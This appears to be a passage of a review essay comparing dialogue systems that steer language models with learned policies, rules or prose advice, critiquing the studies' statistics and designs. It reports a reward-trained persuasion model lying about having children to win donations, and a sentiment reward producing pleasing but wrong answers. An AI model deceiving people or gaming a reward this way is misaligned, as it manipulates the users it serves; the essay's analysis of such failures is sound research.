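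The individual statements are more informative than the totals:

| Statement about the counsellor | Scale | Unconstrained | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was warm and caring | 1 to 5 | 2.85 | 3.89 |
| Understood me, and I understood it | 1 to 5 | 3.65 | 3.67 |
| Let me say everything I wanted to say | 1 to 5 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Helped me recognise the need to change | 1 to 4 | 2.24 | 2.96 |
| Pushed me on when I was unwilling to say more | 1 to 4 | 2.03 | 2.63 |
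| Focused on my weakness | 1 to 4 | 1.62 | 2.19 |

Nearly half of DREAM's lead in rapport comes from the statement about warmth. Participants did not feel better understood or freer to speak. The counselling scores were equal because people agreed more with both the favourable and the unfavourable statements about DREAM, and the two shifts cancelled out. They seem to have found it both more encouraging and pushier.

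The pushiness would fit DREAM's design, since its master policy receives no count of the client's resistance. But these are single items from two questionnaires with 22 statements in all, and about one of the 22 should differ this much by chance. The intervals printed beside them don't help in judging this, because the article labels them as 95% intervals but the one for DREAM's rapport score is exactly one standard error either side of the average, about half the proper width. Allowing for that, the difference in warmth is about 3.5 standard errors and the other three differences in the table are between 2 and 3.

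The policy had no clear effect on people's motivation to change (p = 0.36), after adjusting for their motivation beforehand. Galland and colleagues report a "trend" for the effect to depend on the participant's profile, which they attribute to meta-learning. A pattern at least this strong would appear by chance about one time in seven (p = 0.14). Only 16 participants were receptive or resistant to change, which leaves about four people in each combination of profile and condition. No participant talked to a version of DREAM without meta-learning or one without the hierarchy, so the study can't show that either feature caused any of the results.

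The article's conclusion mentions better adherence to motivational interviewing and better rapport, but participants' ratings of the counselling showed no such gain. None of the questionnaires covered fluency, repetition or delay, and the article includes no participant comments on them.

### What else differed between the two counsellors

Both prompts contained the same instructions and background material. The unconstrained model's prompt also defined the participant's profile, while DREAM's also included the labelled example utterances and the chosen move.

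The examples probably favoured DREAM, because showing the model what an empathic reply sounds like might be enough to make its replies warmer. A third group could have tested this by talking to a model that had the same examples but chose its own moves from the same list. If that model had seemed as warm as DREAM, the examples would explain the warmth.

DREAM also had a version tuned to each profile, while the unconstrained model was given the profile in plain words, and it is hard to tell which helps more. The questionnaire that assigned the profiles may not have worked for everyone. It subtracts the average of five "negative" statements from the average of five "positive" ones, and a score above 2 counts as open to change. The positive statements for exercise are benefits of exercising, but those for smoking and alcohol are benefits of smoking and drinking, such as relief from tension.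 Unless the team reversed these scores, a smoker who loves smoking would have counted as open to change and talked to the version tuned for that profile. Only nine participants chose those topics, so any such mistake can't have affected the overall results much.

The 150-character limit on replies, about 25 words, applied to both conditions but may not have affected them equally. DREAM makes one move at a time, which usually fits. An unconstrained model often reflects, reassures and asks a question in the same reply. The example reflection about the smoker's ten minutes on the balcony takes 122 characters, which leaves only 28 for a question. The limit may have made the unconstrained model sound curt, but it may also have helped by preventing tiresome lectures. I expect the curtness had the larger effect on warmth, though the experiment provides no way to check.

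The unconstrained model probably replied faster, because DREAM has to classify each utterance before it can reply. Even a short pause is noticeable in a spoken conversation. The article doesn't report response times.

The counsellor's face may have amplified small differences in the text. *Virtual Agent for Real-Time Motivational Interviewing* (Galland, Younsi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the counsellor's facial expressions adapt to the user's. If DREAM's words made people smile a little more, the counsellor may have smiled back, and participants may have credited the policy with the effect of the facial expressions.

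The experiment therefore compares two complete counsellors. It modestly supports the idea that a policy can steer a modern language model without making people feel less understood. Even this support is tentative, because with so few participants, a half-point drop in mutual understanding could easily have gone unnoticed.

### A virtual child who can leave

Lilobot is a training program that plays a bullied child while the user practises being a helpline counsellor. A hand-written belief-desire-intention model controls the dialogue, using rules to track what the child believes, wants and will do next. If a trainee asks how the bullying makes the child feel, the program recognises the question, raises the child's belief that the trainee can be trusted, and selects a reply. Trainees should work through five phases, from building rapport to wrapping up, and the child may leave the chat if a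 trainee gives advice too early or shows no sympathy.

The original program picked one of four prewritten replies at random and often failed to interpret unexpected sentences. In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) added a small language model, Llama 3.2, to match the trainee's message to a known type of question, rewrite the selected reply to suit the conversation, and generate a reply when nothing matches.

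They asked 37 adults with university degrees to talk to both versions for 15 minutes each, in random order. The ratings run from −3 to 3:

| Measure | Rules only | With language model | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.00 to 0.82 |
| Natural behaviour | −0.19 | 0.14 | −0.16 to 0.77 |
| Engagement | 1.84 | 2.01 | −0.15 to 0.47 |
| Attitude towards the child | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.08 to 1.27 |
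| Overall experience | −0.02 | 0.46 | 0.08 to 0.81 |

When asked to choose, 26 of the 37 people preferred the version with the language model. The evidence that the language model improved attitude and overall experience is good. It is weaker for natural behaviour, the measure closest to fluency, where Al Owayyed and colleagues put the probability of an improvement at about 90%.

This experiment measures what a language model adds to a controller, whereas DREAM's designers asked what a controller adds to a language model or takes away from it. Lilobot's score of 0.14 for natural behaviour is barely above neutral. Llama 3.2 wasn't tested playing the child on its own, so we can't tell whether the rules or the small model's own limitations kept the score low.

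The team also didn't measure how much control remained. When the language model improvises a reply, it bypasses the rules, so the trainee's message apparently doesn't change the child's beliefs. A few such replies make the program more adaptable, but many would turn it into an ordinary chatbot with a persona. The article doesn't report how often the model improvised.

The language model took 15 to 25 seconds to answer, so the team slowed the rule-based version to match. Ten participants still complained that the rule-based version was slow, while six said the same of the language model. A dull answer may feel slower than an interesting one after the same wait. The added delay also made the rule-based child worse than it would be in practice, where it could reply at once.

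Seven participants complained of abrupt endings with the rule-based version and three with the hybrid. Some of these endings were intentional, since the child is supposed to leave a careless counsellor. But the rule-based recogniser also misread some messages. In a separate test on 12 messages containing 14 intentions, it identified 12 of the intentions and the language model identified all 14. If the recogniser misses a trainee's sympathetic remark, the child may leave for no apparent reason, so better understanding can make even a strict controller feel less arbitrary.

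### Good technique, annoying conversation

*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* describes Aimi, a text-based coach that uses fixed steps instead of a learned policy. One prompt checks whether the client has met the goals of the current phase, another plans a reply using strategies suited to that phase, and a third writes it. The program normally moves through the four phases of motivational interviewing in order, but if a client in the planning phase starts to doubt the goal, the program returns to the evoking phase.

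In the study, 18 adults in Singapore each had three text conversations of about 20 minutes: with Aimi, with a newly trained human coach, and with a rule-based agent that offered answers to click on. All the participants pretended to be physically inactive, although 12 of them met the recommended level of exercise. An expert in motivational interviewing coded the transcripts. The table shows medians:

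| Measure | Aimi | Human coach | Rule-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Share of reflections that were complex | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Share of questions that were open | 90% | 61% | 50% |
| Change talk as a share of change and sustain talk | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Users' rating of the language, 1 to 5 | 3.58 | 4.00 | 3.12 |
| Users' rating of empathy, 1 to 5 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
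| Response time | 4.8 seconds | 38.1 seconds | almost none |

By the expert's count, Aimi kept to the method about as well as the human coach and better than the rule-based agent. It scored higher than the human coach on open questions and change talk, and both differences were statistically significant, but the change talk came from people playing a role. With the rule-based agent, the clients could only click on prepared answers, so the 67% partly reflects what the designers wrote.

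Users' ratings of the three coaches did not differ significantly overall, but 18 people are too few to show that the coaches were equally good. The order of the conversations was also not fully balanced, and participants may be less patient when they describe the same imaginary problem for the third time.

In their comments, people liked that Aimi understood what they wrote and could bring a wandering conversation back to the subject. Their most frequent complaint was that it kept paraphrasing them. One man said the coach "repeated my sentences all the time to agree with me" and that this became annoying. Others found the replies too long, or wanted a suggestion and got another question.

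The researchers call this a "fidelity-engagement" paradox, because the expert gave credit for the same reflections that irritated users. Lay people and experts disagreed in much the same way when Sun and colleagues added counselling strategies to GPT-4's prompt. This disagreement is a serious problem for using expert coding as a reward. A policy trained to increase the number of reflections would probably learn to paraphrase even more, and a simulated client would be unlikely to object.

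The workflow doesn't explain all of these complaints. Participants also said the human coach gave too little concrete guidance, so that complaint is partly about motivational interviewing itself. The paraphrasing isn't unique to workflows either. The Aimi researchers note that users of the counsellor in *Virtual Agents for Alcohol Use Counseling*, which worked from a single prompt, also found its many complex reflections redundant. A language model told to practise motivational interviewing may overdo reflections whether or not a controller chooses them. Testing Aimi against the same Llama model with one good prompt would have shown how much the workflow contributed.

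Aimi's response time was acceptable. Despite several calls to a language model, 90% of its replies arrived within 6.5 seconds. Participants complained far more about the human coach's delays, as a typical reply from the coach took over half a minute.

### The same question in different words

The clearest complaints about rigidity come from children. In *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection*, Sharma, Sha and colleagues (2026) built a chat program for a summer camp where children designed robots. The program asks about their goals, plans and progress by following a state machine, a fixed map of steps and the conditions for moving between them. When a child types an answer, a small Llama model checks whether it is detailed enough. If it isn't, the model writes a follow-up question. The program moves on once an answer passes or the child has had three follow-ups.

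Nine children aged 9 to 13 each used the system for about six minutes, and they tried no other system for comparison. The model wrote 24 follow-ups, nine of which led to a fuller answer. One child answered "coding" and, when asked what exactly, explained that the robot could now move and say word problems. The average answer grew only from 2.6 to 3.6 words, and some answers became shorter.

In four of the 15 follow-ups that failed, the model misunderstood the activity. One child reported working on the robot's hair and lashes, and the model replied that this didn't seem to be about the day's work, although decorating the robot was part of the camp. This was the language model's mistake, since the state machine would have accepted the answer. The model also accepted 12 inadequate answers, including the single word "because".

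The other 11 ignored how the child felt, mostly in one conversation. When that child typed "leave me alone", the program offered to keep listening and asked for one small thing about the day. Both parts were at fault, because the model was checking for detail and missed the refusal, and the state machine had no step for a child who wanted to stop.

The same child later complained that the robot "kept asking the same thing repeatedly, just in a different sentence". Other children also found the questions repetitive or too numerous. One said there were 27, close to the program's average of about 24 turns per session. Some children enjoyed the attention, and four responded well to the robot's encouragement.

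Measures of wording would miss the kind of repetition described in that complaint. Each follow-up was a new, well-formed sentence, so the program could have scored well on fluency and variety of phrasing, but the follow-ups all served the same purpose. A learned policy that keeps choosing the same move could irritate people in the same way, however much the language model varies the wording, and only a change of move would fix it.

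### Comparing the four studies

In the table below, control means how closely the system kept to its intended method, and fluency means how natural or well written people found its language. A cell is empty if the study didn't make that comparison. Only DREAM's study compared its system with an unconstrained model, and it didn't measure fluency.

| System | Controller | Compared with | People | Effect on control | Effect on fluency |
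|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | Learned policy with two levels | Unconstrained model | 56 | No clear difference in participants' ratings of the counselling | |
| Lilobot | Hand-written beliefs, desires and intentions | The same rules without a language model | 37 | | Natural behaviour 0.14 against −0.19, but the interval includes zero |
| Aimi | Fixed series of prompts | Human coach and rule-based agent | 18 | More reflections per question than the rule-based agent, similar to the human coach | No significant difference in ratings of the language |
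| Learner-reflection agent | State machine | Nothing | 9 | | |

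## Doing without a separate learned policy

To steer a conversation without training a small network to pick the moves, a designer can let the language model pick them, use reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the sentences, have a small model give advice in prose, or use fixed rules. Researchers have tried all four, but only two of the main experiments also included a separate learned policy for comparison.

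### The language model picks the move

The simplest alternative is to give the language model the policy's list of actions and let it choose. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bridging Reasoning and Action*, while studying VLK-RL, a hybrid system for bookings that involve several services. In such conversations, one fact often limits the next choice. For example, someone travelling alone needs a single room and can't check in before their train arrives.

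In VLK-RL, a language model infers these constraints. A second copy of the model questions the first for up to five rounds and rejects any constraints that fail this check. A program matches the rest to entries in the booking database, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning uses this information to choose the next move. The best version used a compressed Qwen1.5-14B as the language model.

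When Zhao, Dai and colleagues removed the policy and let Qwen choose from the same list, it completed fewer tasks than the full system, which succeeded in 72.1% of simulated MultiWOZ conversations. But it did better overall than a policy with no help from a language model, which succeeded in 38.2%. The researchers think Qwen fell short of the full system because it made short-sighted choices, which made it hard to keep to the user's goal and recover from earlier errors.

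The test put the language model at a disadvantage. The printed prompt contains the conversation and the database results but not the verified constraints, so Qwen may have lacked useful facts as well as the policy. It also had to name a move without reasoning first. A newer model that could reason before choosing might do much better.

The other versions show how much the policy depends on what it receives:

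| What the policy received | Success on MultiWOZ |
|---|---|
| No inferred constraints | 38.2% |
| Unverified constraints | 49.0% |
| Only those the model was more than 85% confident about | 60.0% |
| Verified constraints, not matched to the database | 51.2% |
| Verified and matched constraints | 72.1% |

Unverified output can lead a policy to the wrong action because the policy can't distinguish a guess from something the user said. Suppose a traveller is going alone but the language model fills in two guests. The policy skips the question about guests and books the wrong room. During training, this failure also lowers the estimated value of booking at that point, even though booking was the right action and only the number of guests was wrong. Of the 200 conversations the team labelled by hand, 23.5% contained invented facts before cross-examination and 6.5% did afterwards.

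Even so, unverified guesses were better than none. Good information also mattered more than the choice of learning algorithm. With two other algorithms, the verified constraints raised the success rate from 31.2% to 67.8% and from 28.6% to 64.2%.

With real people instead of simulated users, the full system's success rate fell to 51.2%. The people rated its conversations 3.18 out of 5 for a combination of fluency, naturalness and lack of redundancy, but nobody rated the version in which Qwen chose the moves.

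Letting the language model choose from a list of moves keeps much of the control that the list provides, because a program can still reject any move that isn't on it. A designer can also change the list without retraining anything. This adds at most one short model call per turn. The effect on fluency is less certain. In Sun and colleagues' test, GPT-4 chose its own strategies, and lay raters found the resulting replies less empathetic than those it wrote without a strategy.

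The model can also plan a move in more detail than a label allows. In *PsyProbe* (2026), a counselling system, the model predicts which speech acts to use and then writes a plan for each. A plan for an open question might include exploring the client's daily life and avoiding judgmental interpretations.

### Training the model that writes the sentences

Reinforcement learning can instead adjust the language model itself. This removes the need for one component to interpret another's label, but it can make the language worse. Every move in a successful conversation earns credit, as in PPDPP, but so does the wording. If the reward doesn't depend on grammar or tone, a clumsy phrase that often appears in successful conversations can become more common. The early bargaining bots that repeated a few stock sentences had this problem.

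Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in this way. Before each reply, their system, LUSTER, writes out several intermediate steps, including the user's emotion, the user's requirements, a dialogue act and a tone. An engineer can therefore still read which dialogue act was chosen, although the same network also writes the reply.

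The model first imitates human operators, then trains with two rewards. For the sentiment reward, it writes several replies to the same message and a simulated user reacts to each. A positive reaction counts as m = 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. Each reply earns

r = (m − average m) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the reactions. If four replies get reactions of 1, 0, 0 and −1, they earn 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The program discards groups in which every reaction is the same, so the model learns nothing from a simulated user who likes everything.

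The success reward reflects a reply's longer-term effect. Two extra networks estimate the reply's advantage over what the model usually achieves from the same point in the dialogue. The total is a weighted sum of the two rewards.

Feng and colleagues ran 3,000 simulated conversations with each version. Sentiment is the average of the user's reactions. Concept errors are details that a reply leaves out or adds compared with the dialogue act the model has just chosen, so they measure one part of controllability:

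| Version | Success | Sentiment | Concept errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
| With emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Labels and sentiment reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Labels and success reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Labels and both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

Training with the sentiment reward alone made simulated users happier, but the system completed fewer tasks, apparently because a reply can please the user while giving wrong or incomplete information. All three versions trained by reinforcement learning made more concept errors than the version with emotion labels alone. The researchers suggest that this training moved the model away from the replies it had imitated. The errors remained rare, but none of these measures would detect awkward phrasing.

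EmoLoop, an older system with a separate policy and similar rewards, succeeded in 37.2% of conversations in the same comparison. LUSTER already succeeded in 54.4% after imitation, so most of its lead came from the language model and the way it represents the task. GPT-4o mini, prompted without further training, succeeded in 32.3%. It tended to give long descriptions of hotels or restaurants instead of narrowing down the user's choice, and the simulator's parser may have missed some of what it wrote.

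Crowd workers then reported success in 91% of their conversations with LUSTER and 83% with EmoLoop, and rated their feelings afterwards at 4.22 and 3.86 out of 5. Feng and colleagues mark both differences as significant, but with 99 and 86 ratings, an ordinary test for independent groups gives a p-value of about 0.1 for success. LUSTER also asked clarifying questions in 73% of its conversations, compared with 53% for the version trained only by imitation. Such questions can help when a request is vague, but the researchers also found cases of too much clarification.

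A trained 3-billion-parameter model takes little compute to run, but this approach adapts poorly to new tasks. It requires access to the model's parameters, which rules out most commercial models. LUSTER also learned from 8,438 labelled conversations before reinforcement learning began. Switching to a better language model means repeating the training.

### Learning from rewritten conversations

In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained the writing model without having it practise on a simulated user. They started with about 1,000 human conversations for emotional support and another 1,000 in which one person asked another to donate to charity. GPT-3.5 read each finished conversation and suggested better utterances where the supporter or fundraiser had done badly. Such advice is easier to give once the other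 person's reaction is known.

A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 wrote a new ending from the changed utterance onwards, and GPT-3.5 estimated the reward. The team repeated this until the collection was five times its original size, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on it. The model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, according to

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) exp(α[Q(s, a) − V(s)])

Here π₀ is a model that imitates the conversations, Q is the estimated value of token a, V is the value of the situation s, and α sets how much the estimates matter. This formula helps keep the language fluent because reinforcement learning can mostly choose only among words that already sound natural. If π₀ gives a strange word a probability of 0.0001 and the second factor triples it, the word is still very unlikely.

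In the user study, 15 people per task rated the systems from 1 to 5. The donation could be up to $2:

| Measure | Prompted GPT-3.5 | Imitation of the best human conversations | Imitation of the best rewritten conversations | Reinforcement learning on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and fluency, support | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Helpfulness, support | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Naturalness and fluency, donation | 3.7 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
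| Donation by people | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Donation by simulated users | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Reinforcement learning did not make the text sound less natural here, a rare piece of direct evidence on fluency. But the question also covered rapport, and GPT-3.5's very low score of 1.5 probably reflects the prompt more than its grasp of English, since in the printed example it answers a depressed person with a numbered list.

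The gain in donations is much less convincing. With simulated users, the trained model raised 45 cents more than prompted GPT-3.5, but with people it raised only 6 cents more, a small difference given how widely donations varied. Hong and colleagues suggest that the simulation contained more sceptical users, whom their model handled best.

In one printed conversation, the trained model tries to win over a parent by saying "I have children of my own", a lie that none of these scores would detect. The reward depended on the donation, so a successful lie was rewarded as much as an honest argument. A separate policy might not have prevented the lie, since a language model told to make an emotional appeal could also invent children. But if the policy had chosen from a list of moves, an engineer could at least have removed emotional appeals from the list.

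### Advice in prose instead of a label

*MIThinker* uses a 3-billion-parameter model to supply the detail that labels such as "reflection" leave out. Before each of the counsellor's replies, this model writes a paragraph on what the client believes, wants, intends and feels, how much the client trusts the counsellor, and which strategy to use next. A larger model, such as GPT-4o, then writes the reply with that paragraph in its prompt. The small model is still a separate trained component, but it writes advice instead of choosing from a list.

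Counsellors don't write down their thoughts, so the team had a language model reconstruct them from 2,322 counsellors' replies in AnnoMI. They kept a reconstruction only if it helped GPT-4o write something closer to the counsellor's actual reply. In the first training stage, the small model imitates these reconstructions. In the second, it writes its own paragraphs and reinforcement learning increases the sum of three scores, each between 0 and 1:

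R = format + alignment + reasonableness

The format score is 1 if the paragraph contains all the required parts. The alignment score is the share of six items (the strategy and the five judgements about the client) that match the reconstruction. Another model, trained on human preferences, scores reasonableness. The reward is the sum of the three scores, so a complete paragraph with four matching items and a reasonableness score of 0.7 earns 1 + 0.67 + 0.70 = 2.37.

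None of these scores depends on how the client responds. The small model therefore learns to judge well at one point in the conversation, and any plan that extends beyond that point has to come from the human examples.

The team tested the system on 190 simulated clients and counted how often the client became motivated to change:

| What GPT-4o received | Success | Reflections per question | Seconds per turn |
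|---|---|---|---|
| A task prompt only | 31.5% | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| An instruction to choose a strategy first | 37.9% | 0.32 | 4.9 |
| MIThinker's advice | 46.8% | 1.17 | 4.8 |
| Guidance from CAMI, a system of several prompted modules | 53.1% | 0.76 | 32.8 |

MIThinker's advice clearly improved on the plain prompt. It also did better than letting GPT-4o choose its own strategy, at about the same speed, but the difference of 17 clients could be due to chance. CAMI had the highest success rate but took nearly seven times as long per turn. Running its modules in parallel would cut the delay to about 20 seconds, which is still too slow for a comfortable conversation.

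Most of the improvement in counselling style came from imitation. Reinforcement learning raised the number of reflections per question only from 1.11 to 1.17. The success rate was 59% for clients motivated by health but 13% for those motivated by money.

In a separate test on real counselling sessions, the system's strategy matched the human counsellor's 43.33% of the time. Its replies also overlapped more with the counsellor's wording than the other practical systems' replies did, although such overlap is a poor measure of fluency. They scored 6.74 on BLEU-2 and 18.36 on ROUGE-L, two measures of overlap, while a general reasoning model's replies scored 3.94 and 12.01.

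Prose can also carry a mistake that a label would leave out. In one printed session, a smoker whose workplace has banned smoking wants help getting through the day and mentions having a beer and cigarettes after work. MIThinker's paragraph wrongly describes the smoker as asking about the possibility of getting a beer. An engineer reading the paragraph could spot the error, but during a conversation the paragraph goes straight to the larger model as advice.

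This approach gives weaker control than a fixed list, because a clinic would have to search every paragraph for medical advice. Fluency should suffer less than when training changes the writing model, because GPT-4o is unchanged. The small model can also guide other writing models without being retrained, although a new counselling method would need new examples.

### One approved question or none

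A system can make the decision with rules instead of reinforcement learning. *An Auditable Symbolic–RAG–Generative AI Architecture for Goal-Oriented Conversation Orchestration* (González and Díaz, 2026) describes a company website that answers visitors' questions and also tries to collect information about them. An estate agent, for example, may want to know a visitor's budget, preferred location, requirements and contact details. A language model turns the manager's aims into a prioritised list of questions, which a person approves.

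During the conversation, a program called GRACE answers the visitor from company documents and may then add one approved question. Before it can ask, the question has to pass a test of its usefulness to the visitor:

U = 0.4R − 0.2B − 0.2D − 0.2P

R is relevance, B is the burden on the visitor, D is repetition and P is how sensitive the information is. Each is 0, 0.5 or 1. The program considers only questions with U of at least 0 and picks the one that matters most to the company. If no question qualifies, it asks nothing.

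Suppose GRACE is scoring a request for the visitor's telephone number to arrange a viewing. The request is relevant (1), slightly burdensome (0.5) and sensitive (1), so U = 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.1 and the program may include it. If the visitor has already heard the request, D rises to 1, U falls to −0.1 and the program has to leave it out. The company can't override this by giving the request a higher priority. The repetition penalty addresses the complaint people made most often about hand-written controllers.

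GRACE is easier to audit than a learned policy. It marks a goal as complete only when the visitor has supplied the information, and it records the words that justified each change. A reviewer can check those words, the priorities and the test for each question. A learned policy's log can show which move it chose and with what probability, but the reasons for that choice are in its trained parameters. Even NJFun's table doesn't show why a choice is good.

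The audit depends on the language model reading the conversation correctly. In 34 scripted conversations, GRACE had exactly the right record after 101 of 119 turns. When one visitor asked for three bedrooms and a swimming pool, it marked the budget as complete instead of the requirements. This mistake was easy to find in the record, but it could make the program skip the question about money. Completed goals can't become incomplete again, so the record, like DREAM's counts, can't represent a visitor withdrawing an answer.

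González and Díaz measured the accuracy of the record, not whether GRACE chose good questions or sounded natural. They left human ratings and comparisons with other systems to future work. The design should adapt easily to a new business because a manager can supply new goals without training a policy. But it can't learn that a different order of questions works better, and the designers chose the weights in the usefulness test.

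### Do stronger models still need a policy?

One view is that better language models will make a separate policy unnecessary because they can plan the conversation themselves. No dialogue experiment published in 2026 appears to test a separate policy with a frontier model newer than GPT-5.5.

Two studies outside dialogue support this view. *MAPLE* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps using rules learned from experience. The rules helped less with Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and sometimes made performance worse. The researchers suggest that strong models recover from unusual situations by exploring, which strict rules discourage. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), a study of robots controlled by frontier models, a separate planning call that divided the task into steps took extra time without improving performance.

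The opposing view is that stronger models make a policy more useful because they follow its instructions more reliably. There is some evidence that a weaker component can help a stronger one. In *Smarter by the Moment* (2026), strategies from a smaller language model improved a stronger agent's work on tasks such as writing code and answering questions. Those strategies were text, which a strong model can interpret and adapt, so the result is more encouraging for MIThinker's approach than for a policy that outputs only labels.

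Both views can be partly right, as a simple calculation shows. Let q be the share of turns in which the policy chooses a suitable move, c the share of its choices that the model carries out, and m the share of turns in which the model would choose well by itself. If every ignored instruction counts as a failure, the policy helps only when cq is greater than m. With invented figures:

| Model | Carries out the choice (c) | Policy chooses well (q) | Hybrid succeeds (cq) | Model chooses well alone (m) |
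|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 70% | 80% | 56% | 50% |
| Newer | 98% | 80% | 78% | 85% |

The newer model follows the policy much better, and the hybrid improves by 22 percentage points. But the policy now makes results worse, because the model's own choices have become better than the policy's. Even if the model followed the policy perfectly, the hybrid would not exceed 80%. The policy has to improve too if it is to stay useful, perhaps by being retrained with the newer model or by using information that the model doesn't have.

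A clinic may still want some decisions made outside the language model, even when the model chooses better on average. It may need to guarantee that a question about tablets always goes to a pharmacist, or to show afterwards why the system changed the subject. A language model can give a reason for its choice, but the stated reason may not be what produced the choice. These needs are a good argument for checks outside the model, but not necessarily for reinforcement learning. A fixed rule can send the question to the pharmacist, and the language model can choose the moves in the rest of the conversation.
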